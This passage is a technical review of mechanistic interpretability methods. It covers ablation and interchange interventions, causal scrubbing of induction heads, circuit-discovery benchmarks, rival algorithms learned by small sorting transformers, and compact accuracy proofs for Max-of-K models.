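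Miller and colleagues tested whether one of these ablations is the correct one, using small transformers whose weights a compiler writes from a known program. One of these models outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with the same information from another input, so the edge can be left out. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on compiled models because they used resample ablation while the reference circuit was based on zero ablation. When the reference was also based on resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

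The choice of ablation therefore determines which claim is tested. For a sorting model, the investigator has to decide whether "sorting" includes predicting that the next token is a number rather than SEP. Zero ablation tests this ability. Mean ablation over other lists mostly preserves it and tests how the model selects among numbers.

### Interchange interventions

An account of an algorithm should predict how changing activations affects the output, as well as which heads matter. Causal abstraction makes this prediction precise by writing the account as a small program with named intermediate variables and stating which activations hold each variable. An interchange intervention then sets a variable in the program, and the matching activations in the network, to the values they have on another input. If the account is right, the program and the network produce the same output. Geiger (2025)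 uses causal abstraction as a common framework for many methods, including activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing.

For the successor query, for example, the program has one intermediate variable, the current number, and outputs the smallest listed number above it. On [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3] the variable is 3 and the output is 5. On [9, 6, 7, SEP, 6] the variable is 6 and the output is 7. If the variable is changed to 6 while the list remains [8, 3, 5], the program outputs 8. Under this account, the attention queries at the last position hold the current number, so an investigator would record them in the second run and insert them into the first. If the account is correct, the model should then output 8, which is not the answer to either original input.

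The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of such swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes how an account can score highly while explaining nothing. If the program's only variable is the final answer, any activation that already contains the answer will pass, because all the program does is return that answer. The sorting example avoids this problem because the predicted output is 8, while a patch that carried over the finished answer would produce 7.

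A low score can also mislead. Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a variable that records whether the repeated name comes first. Accuracy was 0% when they swapped the variable in any single head of layer 8, about 48% when they swapped it in the combined output of that layer's heads, and about 70% when they swapped it in the residual stream after the layer. An investigator who tested only one head at a time would have concluded that the layer doesn't carry this variable.

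### Directions that work only when patched

A variable may occupy a single direction in an activation with hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search looks for this direction by training it on pairs of inputs until the swap has the desired effect. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length one, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ along it gives

$$\mathrm{act}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top \mathrm{act}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top \mathrm{act}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

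In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is always $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

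If the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two values equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears completely successful, but the third value, which normally carries the number, is still 1. The output changed because the patch used variation in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

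Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in layer 8's MLP to carry the order of the two names, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. At least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions can't affect its output, so many directions in it have no effect. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, or the heads that read the residual stream, and patched again.

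| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream passes the check, but the one in the MLP layer mostly fails it. Another warning sign is that a single direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer containing it.

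Wu and colleagues reproduced the main accuracies, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP layer, but rejected the word "illusion". In their view, a method that flips 4% of predictions has found nothing, so nobody should be misled. They add that a change in the logit difference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. In this experiment, however, the model's average logit difference was much larger, about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it changes the odds roughly fivefold. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components often share one signal, so a component can matter without flipping the answer on its own.

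Wu and colleagues also tried to show that the check rejects good directions. In the small network, they took the direction that really carries the number and removed the part that doesn't affect the output. Patching from 5 into 1 then gave 1.8 instead of 5. But they didn't rescale the remaining vector to length one, which the patching formula requires. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. The misleading direction passes too, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output, and removing the ineffective part reduces both vectors to it. The small network therefore illustrates the problem but can't be used to test the check, and the evidence for the check comes from GPT-2.

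The two groups disagree most about what such a direction means. Wu and colleagues think it reflects how networks represent information across many dimensions. The distinction that Makelov and colleagues draw still matters to anyone asking which route the model uses on ordinary inputs.

### When the mapping can fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They passed an activation through any invertible function, swapped part of the result and converted it back. They proved that any network can then match any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the hidden layers can lead to every possible output.

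An intuitive reason is that if each input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough function can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variable from that input. The function then performs the computation that the account attributes to the network.

Using nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights. They also matched the task's algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. An investigator using such maps could appear to confirm both the successor query and the rank formula in the same sorting model. Linear maps avoid this result, but they assume that the model stores its variables linearly, and some models don't.

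Untrained models are a useful control because if the same search does as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score is not evidence of what training produced. Sutter and colleagues did find one trend in the method's favour, which was that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training went on. A report of interchange accuracy should therefore state how flexible the map was and what score it reached on an untrained copy of the model.

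### Causal scrubbing and induction heads

An interchange intervention tests the variables the investigator names. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also tests the claim that nothing else in the model affects the behaviour. The investigator states which activations could come from a different input without changing that behaviour, replaces them all at once and checks whether performance drops.

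In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They then tested predictions only after tokens where repeating an earlier pattern tends to help. For instance, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so a second "urs" should be followed by another "ley".

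On these tokens the model's loss was 0.160. When the induction heads received a different text while the rest of the model received the correct one, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the induction heads' contribution, and each hypothesis is scored by the share of that contribution that remains after scrubbing.

The first hypothesis was close to the mechanism Elhage and colleagues had described. Under this hypothesis, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the embedding at the relevant position, and their keys depend only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back. The researchers rewrote the model so that each of these inputs could come from a separate text. Everything that was irrelevant under the hypothesis came from another text.

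| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
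| 5. Separate typical from atypical positions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement allowed for first-layer heads that often attend to the current token and so change its representation predictably. The next allowed for longer matches, since an induction head might respond more strongly when two consecutive tokens repeat. Separate scores for queries, keys and values can overstate how well the account holds. In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores, so three modest-looking errors can combine into a large one.

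The researchers found a false negative in going from refinement 2 to refinement 4. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Since all copies have the same embedding, this is equivalent to attending to the current token alone. But scrubbing took the attention pattern from another text, where the copies were in other places, so the equivalence no longer held. Once the researchers wrote the equivalence into the hypothesis, the combined score rose from 76% to 86%.

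Vague hypotheses cause false positives. For example, a claim that every activation matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100%. This is partly why Refinement 3 scored highest, and the researchers still looked for a more specific hypothesis, even though it scored lower. These hypotheses specify only which inputs each part depends on, not what function it computes. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that these heads continue repeated patterns. It refutes, for this model and these tokens, the claim that the heads use only the simple two-head mechanism. The scores were lower when measured on all tokens.

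### Benchmarks for circuit discovery

Benchmarks can at least make methods comparable by fixing the choices that alter a score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, provide four tasks with a fixed altered input for every prompt. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. For a circuit $C$, a full model $M$ and a model $\varnothing$ with everything ablated, the faithfulness score is

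$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the original and the altered input's correct answers. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

Mueller and colleagues measure this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds with a share $k$ of the edges, then

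$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Components that help the model do the task raise CPR, and higher is better. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. Leaving out the negative name movers, for example, may push $f$ above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. An account of how the model works should include these heads, so CMD is the better guide for testing an algorithm. However, both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges, which a person might hope to understand, cover only a twentieth of the range.

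On this benchmark, the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect from gradients or trained a mask that switches components on and off. Distributed alignment search was the best method for finding variables. Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of features without being told which variable to look for, and those features did no better than single neurons. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, which lets them check whether a method picks the right edges. The correct circuit is unknown for the other models, so a good score there shows only that the method does well under this ablation.

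Much circuit research has studied GPT-2 small, which answers 92% of the benchmark's indirect-object prompts correctly but only 6% of its simpler multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on different mechanisms from larger models.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Non-linear maps substantially improved results on locating variables. Given the proof by Sutter and colleagues, those improvements should not count as evidence about the network until the same maps have been tested on an untrained model.

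## Checking whether a different algorithm fits the same behaviour

As Qi and Zhong's models showed, a model can give the same correct outputs whether it sorts by the successor query or by the rank formula. Patching can rule out another algorithm only if someone has already thought of it. To find other possible algorithms, an investigator can retrain the model from different random starting weights, change the training data, and test the model on other list lengths and on lists that rarely or never occur in training.

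Accuracy can also reach its maximum in models whose mechanism is only partly formed. Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers to sort by swapping neighbouring numbers. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for producing a sorted list without showing it which swaps to make. In the accurate models, the attention scores at the last position roughly follow the sizes of the numbers, and the model tends to swap the neighbours whose scores differ most. Nearly all the models for six-number lists chose correct swaps every time once their embeddings had more than 16 dimensions, but the match between the scores and the order of the numbers kept improving up to about 30 dimensions. Even in accurate models, the largest score difference predicted only about 76% of the swaps.

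### One task, two solutions

Gatmiry and colleagues found an alternative algorithm by changing only the starting weights. Their transformers have two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP layer, and no position encodings. The task is to sort distinct integers, which one attention layer would be enough to do. In most experiments, they trained on lists of 16 numbers and tested every length from 2 up to the size of the vocabulary.

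All of these models sort perfectly at the training length. Removing the first attention layer reduced every model's accuracy to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model two-stage if removing the second attention layer also reduces its accuracy to roughly zero, and single-stage if it keeps full accuracy without that layer. Only the two-stage models stayed accurate on longer lists.

In a single-stage model, the current number attends to several slightly larger numbers, usually most strongly to the correct one. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that attention selects a few candidates and that the MLP layers and the unembedding then pick the right one.

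Two-stage models can sort lists of consecutive integers in random order, but single-stage models can't, so these lists separate the two groups without any change of length. Every gap between neighbours in sorted order is 1 in such a list. With a vocabulary of 256 numbers, gaps of 1 make up only a sixteenth of the gaps in a random list of 16, but half in a list of 128 and all in a list of 256. Single-stage models therefore seem to fail on long lists largely because those lists contain so many close numbers.

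How badly single-stage models fail on fully consecutive lists depends on the lists they were trained on. Among models trained on lists of 32, the single-stage ones got 89% of the predictions right and the two-stage ones got all of them right. If errors were independent, a model with 89% accuracy would sort fewer than 3% of these lists without a mistake. A random test set would never have revealed the problem, because random sampling produces a fully consecutive list about once in $10^{39}$ draws. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, scored 100%.

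Gatmiry and colleagues built lists with one wide empty interval and tested whether models could jump across it. Every model handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it, and this limit was lower for models trained on longer lists. Two-stage models typically handled wider gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

### How the two layers share the work

Most two-stage models still answer correctly without their second attention layer when the next number is exactly one larger than the current one. As the gap between the two numbers widens, the first layer puts less attention on the unsorted list and more on SEP and on numbers already in the output, none of which can be the answer. Gatmiry and colleagues infer that the first layer mainly handles small gaps and the second mainly handles large ones.

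Removing a layer can also break a model for reasons unrelated to sorting, so they tested this division by forcing attention onto chosen numbers in 23 two-stage models. The lists had 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512. In one intervention, they made the second layer attend to a chosen number. In the other, they made the first layer attend to a chosen number, but let the change reach the output only by routes that bypass the second attention layer. An intervention succeeded if the model then output the chosen number.

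At a gap of 1, the success rates varied widely between models, and both interventions worked on the same input about 20% of the time. Redirecting the first layer worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at a gap of 20, while redirecting the second layer worked close to 100% of the time. Since redirecting the second layer's attention changes the answer at larger gaps, that layer can't just be supplying a constant signal that the model needs.

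The first layer also influences where the second one looks. At average gaps, the second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. To study the connection, Gatmiry and colleagues considered a simplified case in which the first layer attends to a single token from each position. The second layer's attention score is then

$$s(z, x, t, y) = \mathbf{q}(z, x)^\top \mathbf{k}(t, y)$$

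Here $z$ is the current number and $t$ is a candidate for the next one. The first layer attends to $x$ from the current position and to $y$ from the candidate's position. Changing $y$ made almost no difference, but changing $x$ moved a band of high scores that runs from $z$ to $x$. The first layer therefore seems to pass on an upper bound. If the current number is 250 and the first layer attends to 270, the second layer attends mainly to numbers between 250 and 270. This information enters through the second layer's queries, whereas an induction head receives the previous-token head's output through its keys.

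Gatmiry and colleagues then set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to different numbers. Averaged over the 23 models, the second layer's most-attended key usually lay between 250 and the forced number. This key rose with the forced number but levelled off at about 300, however large the forced number was. The pattern broke down for forced numbers only slightly above 250. When they split the first layer's attention among two to four numbers, the second layer mostly followed the smallest, which is consistent with a search for the next number.

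The two kinds of model also differ in how many keys receive an attention weight above 0.04. At the training length, this candidate set has about 1.5 keys in each layer of a two-stage model and 3.6 in the first layer of a single-stage model. At eight times the training length, the first layer's set grows to 3.1 keys in two-stage models and 8.7 in single-stage models. In two-stage models, the second layer's set grows faster than the first's and reaches about 6 keys at sixteen times the training length.

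The explanation built on these measurements is partly conjecture. Gatmiry and colleagues only hypothesise that the narrower search makes the second layer more accurate, and that this and the division of labour by gap size explain the success on longer lists. Two-stage models also do not all work alike. In a separate set of 17, subtracting the first MLP layer's output just before the final readout barely affected 12 models but changed more than half the predictions of the other five.

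### What decides which solution appears

Small changes to the scale of the starting weights determined which solution the models learned. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 models per setting with a vocabulary of 128 numbers. When both layers started with weights of the same scale (a standard deviation of 0.01), 26% of the models became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012 instead. They suggest as a plausible explanation that larger starting weights produce larger early gradients, so the layer with the larger weights learns the task first.

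Task difficulty and model size also affect which algorithm a model learns. Nearly all models trained with a vocabulary of 64 numbers were single-stage, while most trained with a vocabulary of 512 were two-stage. With a vocabulary of 256, increasing the embedding width from 32 to 80 dimensions reduced the two-stage share from 100% to zero. An investigator could train dozens of models in one setting, find the same mechanism in all of them and still miss the other algorithm. Varying the seed is a much stronger check when the vocabulary and width also vary.

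Models can generalise to longer lists without a second stage. Gatmiry and colleagues found a setting with two heads per layer in which every model was single-stage but stayed accurate on longer lists. One-layer models with two heads also stayed accurate. The failure on long lists therefore occurs in single-stage models with one head, and either a second head or a second layer can prevent it. Removing either head from the one-layer models destroyed most of their accuracy, even though one head would have been enough to learn the task at the training length.

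The same architecture gave the opposite result when the task was only to find the smallest number in a list that could contain duplicates. Single-stage models generalised better to longer lists, though they were worse at handling duplicates. Two-stage models failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists.

Gatmiry and colleagues have a hypothesis about the duplicates. If the minimum has attention score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has score $a_2$, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

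$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

With ten copies, the minimum needs a lead of about 2.3, and an extra layer may help create that lead. The number of stages alone isn't enough to predict which model will generalise. An investigator also needs to know which inputs each solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as lists grow.

### How the training lists shape the heads

Training data can produce rivals even when the architecture stays the same. Urdshals and Urdshals varied the lists they gave to their one-layer, two-head sorting model and found three main arrangements:

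- In vocabulary splitting, each head copies numbers from its own parts of the range.
- In copy suppression, one head copies numbers from the whole range, while the other attends to similar numbers and lowers their logits. Its OV diagonal is negative.
- In one-head sorting, one head does the work and the other's QK and OV tables are orders of magnitude smaller.

The clearest comparison comes from ten-number lists in which Urdshals and Urdshals kept the minimum gap at 2 and varied the maximum. The mean gap stayed between 4.0 and 5.2.

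| Largest allowed gap | Variance of the gaps | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 2.0 to 6.8 | One-head sorting |
| 12 to 19 | 7.6 to 10.5 | Copy suppression |
| 21 or more | 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary splitting |

Urdshals and Urdshals think that the second head helps little on regular lists, so weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, shrinks it, while on more varied lists it helps enough to remain. Splitting the range may also help with close numbers, because the QK scores of a head that covers a short stretch can fall more steeply from one number to the next than those of a head that covers all 51. Consistent with this, the stretches were shorter and the scores steeper when the mean gap was smaller.

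The mean and variance of the gaps alone don't determine the arrangement. Lists of ten numbers with a mean gap of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 led to copy suppression, but lists of 22 numbers with almost the same values, 2.3 and 2.6, led to vocabulary splitting. The order of training also matters. A vocabulary-splitting model switched to copy suppression after further training on lists with closer numbers, but a copy-suppressing model didn't switch back after further training on the standard lists. Urdshals and Urdshals tested three seeds for the standard model and didn't vary seeds systematically elsewhere, so the boundaries in the table are approximate.

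When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy didn't change, but the loss rose slightly and the output probabilities became flatter. The head therefore makes the model a little more confident in its correct answers, and measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this effect.

This is surprising for a head that lowers the logits of the numbers it attends to. If it attended in the same proportions as the copying head, and its OV table were negative on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, it would lower the correct number's logit most and make the model less confident. The gain must come from something else, such as small differences in attention between the two heads, off-diagonal entries or layer normalisation. The ablation doesn't show which of these is responsible.

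### A smaller circuit for indirect objects

Alternative algorithms also exist for the indirect-object task, which GPT-2 small solves with a circuit of 26 heads over many layers. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model with one layer, two heads and no MLP on a symbolic version of the task, in which the token MID marks where the answer belongs. The answer is John for the sequence "John, Mary, Mary, MID" and Mary for "John, Mary, John, MID".

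The two-head model always gave the right answer, while a one-head model split its probability about equally between the two names. In the two-head model, the first head attends to both names in the opening pair and promotes both. The second attends to the repeated name and to the other name in the pair, and its output mostly promotes the correct name over the wrong one. If $c$ and $w$ stand for the directions of the correct and wrong names, the heads add roughly

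$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

The wrong name cancels out. Adhikari notes that the match is imperfect because the second head's output also points partly along $c$ and $c + w$.

A model with two layers and one head in each reached similar accuracy in a different way. When Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input the second layer used to form its queries, accuracy fell by nearly 100%. The same subtraction reduced accuracy by about 93% for the values and about 27% for the keys. The second head therefore depends heavily on the first, whereas the two heads in the one-layer model work in parallel.

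The task is much narrower than the one for GPT-2. It has six names and one fixed layout, which allow only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. This left no unseen sequences for testing, so the perfect score can't rule out memorisation. Adhikari suggests that circuits in language models may be more complex because those models learn many tasks at once, but the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment does show that solving a task of this form isn't in itself evidence for the mechanism found in GPT-2 small.

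### Several explanations of one network

So far, the alternatives have been different networks with the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examine a harder case, in which several incompatible explanations of a single network pass the same tests. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a good explanation.

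They used networks small enough to check almost every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two directions:

1. Starting with circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.
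2. Starting with algorithms, they tested two candidates and looked for neurons that matched each candidate's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

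These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because they count the same algorithm again each time it is found in different neurons. Logic gates are an unusually permissive test. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, while the successor query has to give the right answer for thousands of combinations. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when one network had to learn up to four gates at once, which suggests that fewer explanations fit richer behaviour. They acknowledge that language models may differ from their small networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

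A stricter test can sometimes decide between competing explanations, much as the completeness criterion reveals a duplicate component missing from a circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which nodes A and B both copy an input, and the output is "A or B". Choosing the smallest faithful circuit would wrongly reject the one with both nodes. Only that circuit matches the network whichever node an investigator sets to 0.

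Another reply is that different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. They built separate prompts from rare and common words and ran the extraction three times for each model and set of prompts.

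The circuits differed in their edges, even between repeated runs with equally common words. But edges found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from rare and common words were also interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many equivalent sets of edges for the same computation.

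The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, ablation had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference in both structure and function. For the Pythia models, the smallest accuracy difference the tests could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests didn't examine individual token positions or features inside a component.

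This reply therefore accepts that circuits aren't unique but disputes the conclusion drawn from that. Other results show that what follows depends on the case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that aren't functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, in general, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones produce nearly the same final vector. If the correct answer scores well above the others, these circuits also make the same prediction. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

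Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts or controls the model well enough for the purpose. This works only on inputs where the explanations agree. To predict whether a sorting model will cope with a list of close numbers, we need an explanation that is right for that list, and good predictions on ordinary lists may not show which explanation that is.

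### When two algorithms turn out to be close

Two networks can also look more different than they are. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two well-known rival algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Both algorithms place each number on a circle. The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza adds the two points as vectors, so the length of the result depends on how far apart the points are, and the results fill a disc.

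Two papers from 2025 question how much Clock and Pizza networks differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that Clock networks contain the same disc as Pizza networks, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in the activations of a group of neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information. In one Pizza network for addition modulo 59, a group of neurons responds to numbers spaced about four apart. That group alone leaves many possible answers, but combining it with groups that have different spacings can narrow them to one.

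Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. For example, a single-stage and a two-stage sorting model both answer successor queries, so a description limited to that fits both. Only a description of how they find the successor explains why one of them fails on consecutive integers.

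## Proving accuracy bounds and extracting programs

Patching and ablation test an account only on the inputs researchers try, and there are about $4.6 \times 10^{16}$ ordered lists of ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50. To check a whole account at once, researchers can either turn it into a proof that the model reaches some accuracy over every possible input, or rewrite the network as a short program and compare the two.

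### A guarantee for every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, built such proofs for models that find the largest number in a list, a simpler task than sorting. These Max-of-K models have one layer, one head and no MLP. In the main experiment, K is 4, so each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and gives its answer at the last position. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

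On this account of how the models work, attention scores rise with the size of the key, whatever the current number is, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The OV circuit then copies the attended number. The circuit's diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all but the smallest numbers (roughly 0 to 6), which are the correct answer for only about one input in 7,000. Position and the direct contribution of the current token have little effect.

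The QK table is close to one row repeated 64 times, and some of the shortest proofs rely on this. A sorting head needs a different row for each current number because it has to find the next number in sorted order, so those proofs would have to change to apply to it.

Each proof combines a calculation with a mathematical argument. The calculation takes the model's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The simplest calculation runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how the model works, so an explanation helps only if it shortens the calculation while keeping the bound high.

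Gross and colleagues shorten the calculation by setting whatever the account leaves unexplained to the values that hurt performance most. They call this pessimal (worst-case) ablation. Unlike mean ablation, it guarantees a lower bound on performance, because the real values can't do more harm than the worst ones.

A proof with loose bounds may have to count an input as an error even if the model gets it right. On the input [62, 62, 62, 63], for example, the average scores give 63 about 53% of the attention, and the three 62s share the rest. A diagonal OV entry exceeds the others in its row by about 21.7 on average, so the logit for 63 would lead the logit for 62 by only about 1.5. If the proof shows only that the current token's direct contribution changes this lead by at most 2, it can't rule out an error and has to count one.

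### The price of a shorter proof

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 models. The table gives the average bound for some of them.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified QK table | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step described below | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

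The cubic proof replaces each input with simpler ones that contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For [5, 9, 20, 7], these include [5, 5, 20, 7] and [9, 9, 20, 7]. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 9 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it must be right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The calculation is about four million times shorter, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by less than five percentage points.

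The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they group all numbers well below the maximum together and assume the most harmful OV effect in that group. They also find each component's worst case separately, which can combine values that never occur together. Suppose one component contributes 10 on a first input and 0 on a second, while another contributes 0 and 10. The total is 10 on both inputs, but the separate minimums add up to 0.

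The averaging step reduces this loss. When one component depends mostly on a variable it shares with another, Gross and colleagues move the first component's average for each value of that variable into the second, and then look for the worst case. In the example, this restores the total of 10. On the trained models, it raised the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702.

All these figures describe the same models, so a low bound doesn't mean that a model is inaccurate. The bound does partly reflect how well the account fits the model. Among proofs of the same type, it was higher for models whose QK tables were closer to a single repeated row. For the type with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between models.

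### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is error with no known structure. The QK table is a product of four matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each one with a simple approximation. The individual errors were small, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

For example, suppose that every entry in four error matrices is either $e$ or $-e$, and that the model's width is 32. Each entry of their product is then a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms of size $e^4$. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about $181e^4$ in magnitude. A proof that contains no information about the signs must allow for a sum of $32{,}768e^4$, which is about 181 times as large.

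Multiplying out the matrices would reveal the real error, but it would also make the proof longer. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. They suggest that researchers might later settle for estimates of the typical case.

### Proofs for other small networks

The Max-of-K models have no MLP layers, whose non-linear functions are harder to summarise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP layer in Pizza networks for addition modulo 59. Earlier researchers had established what this layer does by brute force, running it on every pair of numbers.

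Yip and colleagues found a shorter description. Each neuron has a phase, an angle $\phi$ that determines which inputs it responds to, and its output weights use almost exactly twice that angle. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a candidate answer $c$ and one of a handful of frequencies $k$, the neurons together approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

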